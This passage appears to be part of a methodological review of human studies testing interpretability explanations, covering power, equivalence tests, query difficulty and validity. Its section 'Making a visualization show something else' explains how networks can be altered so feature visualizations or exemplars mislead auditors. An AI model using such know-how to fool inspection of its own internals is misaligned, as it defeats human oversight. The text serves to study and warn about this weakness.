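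The appendix doesn't report the fitted model or the assumed variances, so readers can't check the figure of 130. It also doesn't specify whether "half as large" refers to accuracy or to log-odds, which could change the figure substantially. If all responses were independent and people scored 70% with feature visualizations, detecting half of the laboratory difference in log-odds would take about 43 people per condition with nine trials each. Detecting half of the difference in accuracy, or five points, would take about 139.

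The difference between the online and laboratory results also depends on how it is measured. The researchers calculate that the advantage of natural exemplars was 2.1 times as large online as in the laboratory in terms of accuracy, but only 1.35 times as large in terms of odds. Much of the apparent increase may therefore have arisen because the laboratory scores were closer to 100%.

The replication had many more people than the original but fewer units. Each person judged nine units, one from each of GoogLeNet's main building blocks, and 13 people saw the same main trials as one laboratory participant. With 13 responses per image set and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 4.6, so the 1,170 responses per condition carry about as much information as 250 independent ones.

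Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that a replication should use a new but comparable sample of stimuli, just as it uses new participants. The online study meets only half of this standard, because it used new participants but the same images. Keeping the images was sensible because the study was meant to test whether crowd workers give usable data, and new images would have added another possible reason for any change. The main result would probably hold for other units. If the advantage of natural exemplars varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, nine units would give a standard error of 5 points, compared with an observed gap of 19.

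### Few participants with many trials

*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) contrasts social psychology, where many people usually complete a few trials each, with psychophysics, where a few people complete many trials each. Psychophysicists traditionally treat each person as a separate experiment. If they measure an effect precisely in one person and then find it in everyone else they test, it is unlikely to be an artefact of averaging over people who behave differently.

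A study that tests a few people over many trials each supports the claim that an effect exists in individuals and takes a similar form in each of them. This design suits questions about basic processes that most people share, but it doesn't give a precise population average or show how common exceptions are. If all ten participants show an effect, the researcher can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of similar people have it, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

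For averages, *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people increases power the most. If people's true accuracy has a variance of σ², and N people complete T trials each, the variance of the average is approximately

σ²/N + p(1 − p)/(N × T).

This has the same form as the earlier formula for units and responses, so spreading a fixed number of trials over more people can't make the average less precise. How much it helps depends on σ. Suppose accuracy is 82% and the study has 450 trials. If people differ by 3 points, ten people with 45 trials each give a standard error of 2.0 points, and 50 people with nine trials each give 1.9. If people differ by 10 points, the standard errors are 3.6 and 2.3. In many common tasks, responses vary more within a person than between people, so additional trials often increase power.

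The first laboratory experiment appears to fit this pattern. With feature visualizations, participants' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, and chance alone would produce nearly that much over 45 trials at 82% accuracy. With natural exemplars, the standard deviation was about 3 points, less than the 4 that chance could produce. Borowski and colleagues therefore lost little precision by testing only ten people. But all ten were experts and most were close to 27 years old, so scores might have differed more in a more varied group.

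The experiment still had too few trials to show the effect in each participant. Detecting a difference between 82% and 92% in one participant with 80% power takes about 174 trials per condition, nearly four times as many as each participant completed. Collecting that many is harder than in classical psychophysics, where a participant can judge the same faint light thousands of times. Because people can remember photographs, each additional trial needs new images and, to support claims about the whole network, preferably a new unit.

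## How far can small studies and null results be trusted?

Researchers who test explanations on people rarely justify their sample sizes. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user-study papers published between January 2012 and July 2022. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Even counting weaker justifications, such as a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies, 194 of the 220 papers gave none. Some researchers may have done a power analysis without reporting it, but this is probably uncommon, since reporting it would have strengthened their papers. Only 11 papers described their study as preliminary or exploratory.

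Peters and Carman found that most of the papers (150) nevertheless made at least one broad claim about people or users in general, and that 127 of these gave no reason for their sample size. The figure of 150 may exaggerate the problem, because it includes papers that made a single broad claim but were more careful elsewhere. Among the quantitative studies, Peters and Carman found no evidence that broader conclusions came with larger samples.

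Their count ends in 2022, and some newer studies do plan their sample sizes. The 2026 paper *Explanation Navigator* analysed data from 316 participants, only two fewer than its power analysis required. Its statistical model also allowed for differences between participants and between questions. One example doesn't show whether the field has improved.

### Why the required sample varies so much

In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) present software for running user studies and test it with 371 people. Some participants predicted people's credit risk and others predicted whether convicted criminals would reoffend. Each task had six conditions with about 30 people in each, which differed in whether participants saw an AI's prediction and which explanation came with it. From the results, Ma and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference between the conditions with 80% power would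 take 154 participants for the credit task and 22,395 for the reoffending task.

They attribute the contrast to noisier results in the reoffending task, but the standard errors were about 2 percentage points in every condition of both tasks. The tasks differed more obviously in how much average accuracy varied between conditions, from 50% to 76% in the credit task but only from 53% to 58% in the reoffending task. Six averages with standard errors of 2 points would span about 5 points by chance, so there may be no effect for a sample of 22,395 to detect.

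The figure is also hard to reproduce. The standard deviation of the averages in the credit task was about 4.7 times that in the reoffending task. If the noise is equal, the required sample grows with the square of this ratio, to about 3,500 participants. The paper doesn't report the effect sizes behind its calculation, so readers can't tell where the rest of the difference comes from.

Ma and colleagues warn that neither number applies directly to a new experiment, because both depend on the differences that happened to appear in one study. A researcher who cares only about improvements of at least ten points could plan for that difference in either task, and would need similar sample sizes for both because the noise is similar.

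### Missed effects and exaggerated effects

A study with low power will probably miss a real effect. If it finds a significant effect, the estimate will probably be too large, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample.

Suppose one explanation is truly five points better than another, unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a researcher tests each explanation on a separate sample of 20 units. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 15 × √(2/20), or 4.7 points. To be significant at an α of 0.05, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 × 4.7, or 9.3 points. This happens in about 18% of such studies, and the other 82% miss the effect. In the significant studies, the observed difference averages about 11.9 points, more than twice the true one.

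In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a type M (magnitude) error, and they call a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. In this example, fewer than 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign, but such errors become common when power falls well below 10%. Exaggeration becomes serious once power falls below about 50%. With 142 units per explanation, power would be 80% and the average significant estimate would be about 5.6 points, close to the true effect.

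When a small study finds a significant effect, the small sample is a reason to expect that the true effect is smaller than the estimate, even though reaching significance with so little data can seem especially impressive. Researchers are also more likely to publish significant results than nonsignificant ones, so a literature of small studies can exaggerate an effect even if every researcher reports their data honestly. Gelman and Carlin recommend checking for exaggeration with an effect size from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be too large.

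### Five experts and 30 features

Some recent studies of SAE features are much smaller than the crowdsourced experiments on channels. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the numerical representations that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. A language model then described features from the texts that activated them most. Five medical experts read the descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the feature would be active on that passage. Half of the passages activated the feature they were paired with.

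After averaging the five ratings, Bouchacourt and Brison found that the panel was right about 27 of the 30 passages. Guessing would do this well about four times in a million, so the descriptions clearly helped. The 95% Wilson interval for the panel's accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. All three mistakes were among the 15 passages that did activate their feature. The panel recognized 12 of those, and the interval is wider, from 55% to 93%.

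The result applies to a favourable set of features. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its description. In an SAE with 3,072 features, as in their main analysis, those 60 would be the top 2%. Recruiting more experts would not have made the sample more representative of the remaining features.

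The 90% figure is also for a panel, and individual experts may have done worse. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. Averaging ratings has a similar effect.

Bouchacourt and Brison call their human evaluation small-scale, but it supports the claim that medical experts can use the descriptions of the best-scoring features. This matters because a language model might have given high scores to descriptions that only a language model could use. Testing typical features would require a random sample from the whole SAE. Including low-scoring features would also show whether people find those harder.

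### Two features and 14 photographs

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked people to predict where SAE features activate in bird photographs. They tested only two features, one that responded to branches and one to water. Participants first looked at five photographs, each divided into 16 patches marked with their activation levels, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then labelled the patches of ten new photographs as low, medium or high. A language model did a similar task using written captions of the patches.

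The researchers kept 16 of the 21 participants, removing those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. The average correlation between a participant's labels and the true levels was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. These averages cover only people who had formed some definite idea of the features, and would probably have been lower with everyone included.

The researchers also tested whether the photographs that were easy or hard for people were also easy or hard for the language model. They gave each photograph one score for the model and another for the participants, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62. This correlation is based on only 14 photographs, because the feature was inactive throughout the other six. The 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from very weak to very strong. With 14 photographs,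 a correlation must be at least 0.53 to be significant. If the true value were 0.3, any significant positive estimate would therefore be much too high.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats the photographs as independent although each belongs to one of two features. The language model and the participants both did better on water than on branches. That difference alone could produce some of the correlation, even if the model and the participants disagreed about which water photographs were hard.

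Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is imprecise but conclude that the study confirmed that their automated score captures explanation quality as people perceive it. Their data support a narrower claim, that people can often find the right patches for two features with easily named content. Testing whether the automated score ranks features as people would requires many more features. Because two features took each participant 25 minutes on average, different participants would probably have to judge different features.

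### Many participants but few explanations

A study with many participants can still be small if they rate few explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* analyses ratings from 167 people, but they rated only 85 explanations from three datasets, with about 24 ratings per explanation. The paper reports 80% power for correlations of 0.5 or more. By the usual approximation, that is correct for the two datasets with 30 explanations each, but power is about 73% for the heart-disease dataset, which has 25.

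In that dataset, none of the seven metrics had a significant correlation with people's ratings. This is weak evidence that the metrics are unrelated to the ratings. With 25 explanations, even an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.40. In the other two datasets, a correlation had to be at least 0.36 to be significant, so the moderate and strong correlations the paper reports there are probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers also tested 42 correlations in each dataset, of which about two would be significant by chance if none were real.

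The combined data are more informative. Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 with overall perceived quality. With this sample size, an observed correlation of 0.1 has a confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.31, so none of the six is likely to be a good general substitute for human ratings of this mixture of explanations. But combining the datasets could hide real relationships within them, because different preferences can cancel out in the average. For mushrooms, people preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes, while for obesity they tended to prefer more comprehensive ones.

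The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from combinations of metrics. Most predictions were poor, and adding metrics beyond three or four usually made them worse. The paper suggests that the metrics don't provide complementary information. But in the heart-disease dataset, the researchers trained each model on only about 20 explanations at a time. With so few examples and seven metrics, a model can easily fit accidental patterns, even if the metrics contain useful information. The best combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction, but this figure is probably too high because it was the best of 127 combinations.

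The study gives researchers reason not to assume these metrics can replace human ratings. It is weaker evidence that the metrics fail in general, because it used only one method of generating explanations and too few explanations to detect moderate relationships reliably.

### No significant difference and no important difference

A non-significant result can occur because two explanations are equally helpful or because the study was too imprecise to distinguish them. A confidence interval helps to tell these cases apart. If the interval for the difference between two explanations is 1 ± 2 points, a large advantage for either is unlikely. If it is 1 ± 15 points, either explanation could still be much better than the other. A difference of 1 ± 0.5 points is statistically significant but may be too small to matter.

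In the main experiment of *Explanation Navigator*, one chatbot told people when an explanation couldn't answer their question, while another also gave them a different explanation that could. Participants later answered questions about charts of how much each factor had contributed to a prediction. On questions that these charts could answer, people who had used the first chatbot scored 79.2%, and those who had used the second scored 80.4%. Each group had about 50 people, who each answered four such questions, so the margin of error on the difference is at least 8 points. The paper accurately reports only that the second chatbot did not significantly outperform the first. This result does not show that the two were equally good for these questions.

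Equivalence testing allows researchers to show that a difference is too small to matter. The usual procedure has these steps:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, Δ, so that any difference between −Δ and Δ is too small to be important.
2. Test whether the difference is significantly greater than −Δ.
3. Test whether the difference is significantly less than Δ.
4. If both tests are significant, conclude that the difference lies within the margin.

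At an α of 0.05, running the two one-sided tests is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate in its own direction. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference, and an imprecise study tends to leave it standing, whereas in an equivalence test the null hypothesis is that there is an important difference, and rejecting it takes precise data.

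### The occlusion experiment

In the 2021 occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found an accuracy of 67 ± 4% with feature visualizations and between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% with the other kinds of reference. These margins are two standard errors. Because each condition had different participants, the margins for feature visualizations and for the 66% condition combine to

√(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

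The advantage of feature visualizations over that condition was therefore 1 ± 5 points, so they could be anywhere from 4 points worse to 6 points better. Six points is a lot in this task, because feature visualizations raised accuracy by only about 7 points over having no references. For the condition with a margin of 5 points, the uncertainty in the difference is larger, at 6.4 points.

Zimmermann and colleagues correctly report that they found no evidence that feature visualizations give people a better causal understanding. Their claim that feature visualizations "do not provide any substantial advantage over other visualizations" is stronger, and whether the data support it depends on what counts as substantial.

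Suppose an advantage is substantial if it is at least 3.5 points, half of the total benefit over no references. The difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so its 90% interval is 1 ± 4.1, or −3.1 to 5.1 points. The upper end is above 3.5, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial advantage. The result would easily pass the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, but this would mean little because 10 points is more than the whole benefit of the references.

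The experiment had 50 participants per condition. If the two kinds of reference were equal, it would have needed about 220 per condition for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 3.5 points.

### The ten-point criterion and scale

The 2023 comparison of nine models gives a more informative null result. People scored about 80% with natural exemplars, which is about 30 points above chance. The study was designed to detect a ten-point difference, or about a third of that margin.

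If unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, including the noise in people's responses. If a newer model then has the same observed average as GoogLeNet, its true advantage is less than about 4.2 points, with 95% confidence. Allowing for eight comparisons, one with each of the other models, raises this limit to about 6.3 points. Allowing for differences between groups of workers as well would raise it somewhat further.

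A ten-point improvement is therefore unlikely for any model that scored no higher than GoogLeNet. The interval can rule out some improvements that the study had little power to detect, because it depends on the observed scores as well as the sample size. An improvement of two or three points remains possible. The paper's title, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, makes a stronger claim than this, since improvements of that size over several generations of models could add up to ten points.

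## How much does the result depend on the images shown?

Scores in these experiments depend heavily on the query images, and most studies have used the easiest ones available. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by activation, and only about one in 31,000 random pairs would contain one of the top 200 and one of the bottom 200. A score of 92% on such pairs doesn't measure how well people can predict a unit's response to more ordinary images.

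### Why extreme images give an upper bound

Extreme queries help participants in two ways. The activation gap between the two images is about as large as the dataset allows, so a vague idea of what the unit responds to is often enough to choose correctly. The strongly activating query also comes from the same end of the activation range as the reference images, so it probably shares their content. Both advantages shrink as the queries become less extreme.

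The bound is approximate. More practice or better references might raise the score, and an odd photograph at the top of a unit's range could be harder to recognize than a typical one further down. Borowski and colleagues planned to follow up with query images whose activations were closer together.

### Moving the queries inward

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, which have similar designs but different training data. The reference images still came from the extremes of each unit's activations, but the strongly activating queries came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile, and the weakly activating queries were also less extreme.

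With natural exemplars, accuracy fell sharply at the first increase in difficulty and kept falling after that. With feature visualizations, accuracy dropped close to chance at the first increase, and the researchers did not test these images on harder queries. The researchers mistakenly kept only 63 of the 80 units the same across difficulty levels, but accuracy also fell rapidly when they analysed those 63 alone.

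Zimmermann and colleagues describe the first step as making the task "only slightly more difficult". The step is small in percentiles but large in rank. Their original queries ranked between 181st and 200th in a training set of about 1.28 million photographs, whereas the 99th percentile is at about rank 12,800. The table shows what this would mean for a unit whose activations follow a normal distribution. The last column assumes that people score 80% on the original queries and that d′ is proportional to the activation gap.

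| Strongly activating query | Approximate rank | Gap between queries, in standard deviations | Accuracy under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 7.2 | 80% |
| 99th percentile | 12,800 | 4.7 | 71% |
| 95th percentile | 64,000 | 3.3 | 65% |
| 85th percentile | 192,000 | 2.1 | 60% |

The first step reduces the gap more than either of the other two, so accuracy could fall most there even if people's understanding didn't break down at any particular point. But the same assumptions imply an accuracy of only about 55% on randomly drawn pairs of photographs. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour, even though they score 80% at the extremes.

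Almost every unit became harder to predict as the queries became less extreme, and the units that people predicted best at the extremes did not reliably stay predictable. A researcher who wants units that people understand across their whole range therefore can't select them by their scores on extreme queries.

### Do harder queries test a different behaviour?

A unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at moderate ones. The task would then be unfair, because the references would explain the first behaviour while the harder queries tested the second. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units, reasoning that a separate small peak at the high end might correspond to a different behaviour. Each unit had a single peak with smoothly declining tails, so they expected the harder queries to involve the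 same behaviour as the original ones.

Two problems weaken this reply. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the difficulty experiment. A single peak can also contain more than one behaviour. *Neurons Speak in Ranges (2025)* reports that a neuron's activations for different concepts follow roughly bell-shaped distributions with different means. If such distributions overlap enough, their sum has only one peak.

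Suppose 1% of photographs show feathers, and these activate a unit 3 standard deviations more strongly on average than the rest. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the combined distribution has one peak and a smooth tail. Nearly all of the 200 most activating photographs show feathers, but only about a quarter of those near the 99th percentile do, and about 2% of those near the 95th. A participant who has correctly learned "feathers" from the references then has no basis for answering most of the harder queries.

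Whether this makes the harder task unfair depends on the claim being tested. If the references are supposed to show what drives the unit's strongest responses, the harder queries are irrelevant. If they are supposed to explain the unit as a whole, people's failure on those queries is evidence against the references as an explanation.

### Answering correctly without the explanation

Participants can also do well by using cues that have little to do with the explanation. In the 2021 occlusion task, where people compared two copies of a photograph with different patches covered, Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how well several simple rules would do without any reference images:

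- **Main object:** choose the copy whose patch hides less of the most prominent object. This rule scored 63 ± 1%.
- **Local contrast:** choose the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. This rule scored 63%.
- **Centre:** choose the copy whose patch is further from the middle of the image.
- **Saliency:** choose the copy whose patch covers the area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of eye movements.

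People with references scored 66% to 67%, at most 4 percentage points more than the two best rules. The main-object rule might do better than people. Three of the researchers applied it by eye, and in 58 of the 180 trials they could not agree on a clear main object, so their choices in those trials were replaced with random ones. The rule's score of 63% is the average of their three individual scores. When Zimmermann and colleagues took a majority vote instead, the rule scored 70 ± 2%.

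Similar accuracy doesn't prove that participants followed these rules, so the researchers also compared participants' answers with the rules' answers trial by trial. They used Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), as they had for pairs of participants. They calculated no kappa for the main-object rule because it gave no clear answer in about a third of the trials. Of the other rules, participants agreed most with the saliency rule and least with the centre rule. No average kappa exceeded 0.40, either between participants and rules or between pairs of participants. A kappa of 0.40 means agreement on about 70% of trials when chance agreement is 50%.

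Some agreement would occur even if participants ignored the rule. A person who is right 67% of the time and a rule that is right 63% of the time would have a kappa of about 0.09 if their errors were unrelated. Higher values suggest shared cues, but a participant could produce them either by deliberately looking for salient areas or by using the references and often arriving at the same area. The network may also respond most to the parts of an image that people find important.

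In the occlusion task, subtracting the score of the control without references leaves 6 or 7 points. The subtraction removes the effect of the query images only if people rely on the same cues in both conditions. Someone with references might stop looking for the main object, and the difference would then understate how much the references helped.

The control also can't remove shortcuts that depend on the references, such as when people rule out the query that resembles the minimally activating references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this shortcut in the task with two photographs. It kept the minimally activating references but replaced the maximally activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

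Elimination is a likely explanation, but the experiment had no condition without references, so some of the 60% may have come from the query images. Participants may also have tried to use the uninformative photographs and been misled, which would make elimination look less effective than it is.

Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores for different networks are not comparable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer scored about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. The general warning is justified, but the reversal is uncertain. Each network's original score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so neither the original 3-point gap nor the reversed one can be distinguished from zero.

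Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click where an SAE feature activates in a new image. With no second image, participants can't answer by elimination. A click scored 0 on the least activating pixel, 0.5 on a pixel with average activation and 1 on the most activating pixel, and the study treated 0.5 as chance. But if a feature responds to a small area, most pixels are below the average. If 80% of them are, random clicks would score about 0.35. This flaw can't explain why models with more localized features scored higher in the study, because it lowers the chance score for those features.

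### Strongest inputs and all activating inputs

Reference images from the top of a unit's activation range can accurately show what activates it most strongly but miss much of what else activates it. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations (2024)* gives an example of a model that had learned a known bias, which was visible in examples from the middle of the range but not in the most strongly activating ones.

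Not every activation needs a specific explanation, though. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods (2024)* divides each neuron's activations into ranges and finds a label for each range. Some ranges received labels for colours and backgrounds, such as "Sky OR Blue", that were similar across most neurons. It treats these activations as unspecialized and less important than the others. If people can't predict small differences within such a range, the reference images may not be the cause.

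An explanation can also be too broad, fitting every input that activates the unit strongly but also many that don't activate it at all. *Beyond Top Activations (2025)* criticizes studies in which people rate an explanation only against a neuron's most activating inputs, because such ratings can't detect this problem. The paper instead measures how well the explanation's fit correlates with the neuron's activation across all inputs.

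Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied this problem in SAE features from language models. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. A feature whose examples are all harmful requests may look like a detector of harmful requests, but if its sensitivity is low, it will miss many of them. They measured sensitivity in three steps:

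1. They collected 15 short passages that activated the feature, of which ten were the most strongly activating and five came from a sample that favoured higher activations.
2. They gave these passages to a language model, without any description of the feature, and had it write ten similar ones.
3. They counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

In an SAE with about a million features, 2,061 were tested, and 1,347 of those had high automated interpretability scores. Although these 1,347 features seemed well understood, 82 of them activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

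Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would activate on five or fewer passages. But chance would rarely produce even one feature that activates on two or fewer, so the 23 worst cases are probably real. They make up less than 2% of the apparently interpretable features. The problem may be more or less common among the 79% of this SAE's features that the researchers excluded, either for activating too rarely or for failing to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

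The method depends on the new passages being similar to the examples that activate the feature. To check this, annotators compared 102 passages with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 passages that did activate it. They rated all 16 passages written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

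These samples are too small to show that the two kinds of passage are equally similar, since the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 18 points. At least one annotator was also an author of the study, though the blinding reduces the risk of bias. The check supports the main finding, because most of the failures involved passages that people couldn't tell from real examples. About one in five was less similar, so the measured sensitivities may be somewhat too low.

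A standard forced-choice trial would rarely expose low sensitivity. Suppose a feature activates on some passages about watermelons but not others. The strongly activating query will be one of the watermelon passages that activate it, and the weakly activating query will come from the vast number of texts that don't, few of which mention watermelons. A participant who concludes that the feature responds to watermelons will answer correctly almost every time. Researchers could test for low sensitivity by choosing weakly activating queries that closely resemble the references.

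### Plotting accuracy against the activation gap

A more informative experiment would sample a unit's whole range and measure how large the gap between two queries must be before people can choose correctly. Psychophysicists do something similar when they vary the brightness of a light and plot how often people detect it. The resulting curve is a psychometric function. For a 2AFC task it has the form

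P(correct) = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ) × F(g).

Here g is the activation gap, and F rises from 0 to 1 as the gap grows. The lapse rate, λ, is the error rate that remains when the gap is very large, for example because people click the wrong image by accident. The curve starts at 50% and levels off at 1 − λ.

Researchers can summarize the curve by its threshold, such as the gap at which people are right 75% of the time. A lower threshold means the explanation lets people make finer distinctions. Under the assumptions in the table above, an explanation that scores 80% on the original extreme queries has a threshold of 5.8 standard deviations, and one that scores 90% has a threshold of 3.8.

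The 2021 occlusion experiment provides a rough version of such a curve. Zimmermann and colleagues divided the difference in activation between the two copies by the activation of the uncovered photograph, and found that people tended to do better when this relative difference was larger. The trend was stronger in one of the two branches of GoogLeNet they tested than in the other. However, the researchers did not set the relative differences themselves, so units with larger ones may also have had clearer features, which would produce the same trend.

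An experiment designed for this purpose would vary the gap within each unit:

1. Divide the unit's activations into levels from lowest to highest. Most SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so inactive inputs need a level of their own.
2. Pair images from different levels to produce several gap sizes. Include pairs from the upper part of the range, because people may find the same gap easier there than in the middle.
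3. Show the same pairs with each explanation and without references.
4. Fit a curve to each condition and compare the thresholds.

The condition without references matters at every gap size, because image cues may be stronger for some pairs than for others. If a study collects 2,520 responses per model and divides them among five gap sizes, each size has 504 responses and a standard error of at least 2 percentage points when accuracy is between 50% and 70%. That is enough to plot a rough curve of accuracy against gap size for the model, but with 30 responses per unit, each unit has only six at each size. Importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and corrects for this in the analysis, can reduce the number of responses needed.

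### Ceiling and floor effects

If a task is so easy that nearly everyone answers correctly, scores can't show which of two explanations is better (a ceiling effect). The same is true if the task is so hard that everyone scores close to chance (a floor effect).

Suppose one explanation gives people a d′ of 4 on extreme queries and another gives them a d′ of 3. If d′ is proportional to the activation gap, accuracy changes as follows:

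| Activation gap | Better explanation | Worse explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.8% | 98.3% | 1.5 points |
| Half | 92.1% | 85.6% | 6.6 points |
| One eighth | 63.8% | 60.5% | 3.4 points |

The better explanation has the same relative advantage at every gap, but the difference in accuracy is largest at half the full gap. Detecting this difference with the same power takes about twice as many independent responses at the full gap as at half, and about nine times as many at one eighth.

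In real studies, accuracy has come close to both 100% and chance. Participants in the first laboratory experiment scored 92% with natural exemplars, so a better explanation could have raised the score only slightly. At the 99th percentile, accuracy with feature visualizations was already so close to chance that harder queries could hardly have lowered it further.

A score near chance is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be useless or the queries may be too similar for anyone to tell apart. Researchers could distinguish these cases by adding units whose behaviour they know, such as output units for named classes, and telling some participants exactly what each unit detects. If those participants also perform near chance at a given gap, the task is too hard at that gap to compare explanations.

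## Does correct prediction show that an explanation is good?

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that researchers want to measure. Whether a 2AFC score measures how good an explanation is depends on what "good" means, which could be any of four properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the explanation matches the computation that produces the unit's activation.
- **Coverage:** it accounts for the unit's behaviour on all relevant inputs.
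- **Intelligibility:** people can take it in and apply it.
- **Usefulness:** it helps people do something they want to do, such as finding a fault in the network.

An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but far too complex to understand. Photographs of birds are easy to understand but may mislead people about a unit that responds to feathers.

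A prediction score is most directly evidence about intelligibility, because people do better with references than without them only if they learn something from the references. It is evidence about coverage only for the kind of query images in the experiment, which are usually extreme. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since many different computations can give the same activations on those images. It measures usefulness only for the task of predicting activations.

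### Making a visualization show something else

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their feature visualizations had nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. They started with two output units of GoogLeNet, for example F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image from any stage of the visualization procedure. Three new units combine these outputs:

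B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k must be at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 100 and some invented activations, the circuit works like this:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic image resembling a donut | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

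Unit A copies F for photographs and D for synthetic images. E classifies even the random noise at the start of the optimization as synthetic, so every step that raises A's activation makes the image more like a donut. The optimization therefore produces a picture of a donut, even though A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues built this circuit into the whole output layer and gave every unit another unit's visualization. In a variant, they made a visualization show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E misclassified a few photographs.

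Their second method needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added a component to each unit in one layer of ResNet-50. This component stays at zero for photographs and dominates the unit's output at higher activations. All 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

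These alterations would fool someone who only looks at the visualizations, but a prediction experiment that tests the explanations on photographs would probably expose them. If the references show donuts and the unit responds to photographs of feathers, participants have no good basis for choosing and should score near chance.

However, if the same experiment used natural exemplars, those for both A and F would show feathers, and people would predict both units equally well. But A's activation depends on a switch that F lacks, and A responds to donuts whenever E classifies the input as synthetic. A high score therefore can't establish that an explanation is faithful to the computation.

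Natural exemplars can also be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues note that their second method could make the extra component determine the unit's response to the most strongly activating photographs, for instance those above the 95th percentile. The exemplars would then show the added behaviour instead of the usual one. A standard prediction experiment might not detect this, because its strongly activating queries come from the same part of the activation range as the exemplars. People could score highly without learning how the unit responds to the other 95% of photographs.

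All of this requires someone to alter the network deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues present it mainly as a proof of concept, but they also advise against relying on feature visualizations to audit a network that someone else has trained.

### How ordinary networks process synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar separation in an unaltered network. If a visualization of the "cat" output unit shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, the visualization and the photographs should activate many of the same units in earlier layers.

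The researchers made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes and recorded the activations throughout GoogLeNet. They measured the similarity of two images in each layer with a rank correlation, which is high if the same parts of the layer respond most strongly to both. They then rescaled the results so that 1 was the average similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 was the average for two photographs from different classes.

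In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations had similarity scores close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain this result. Visualizations are synthetic and look unlike the photographs that the network was trained on, so the researchers recalculated the two reference points with photographs from two other collections, one of which has no classes in common with ImageNet. Photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

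The researchers conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The evidence does count against the faithfulness of these visualizations, but the conclusion is too strong for a few reasons:

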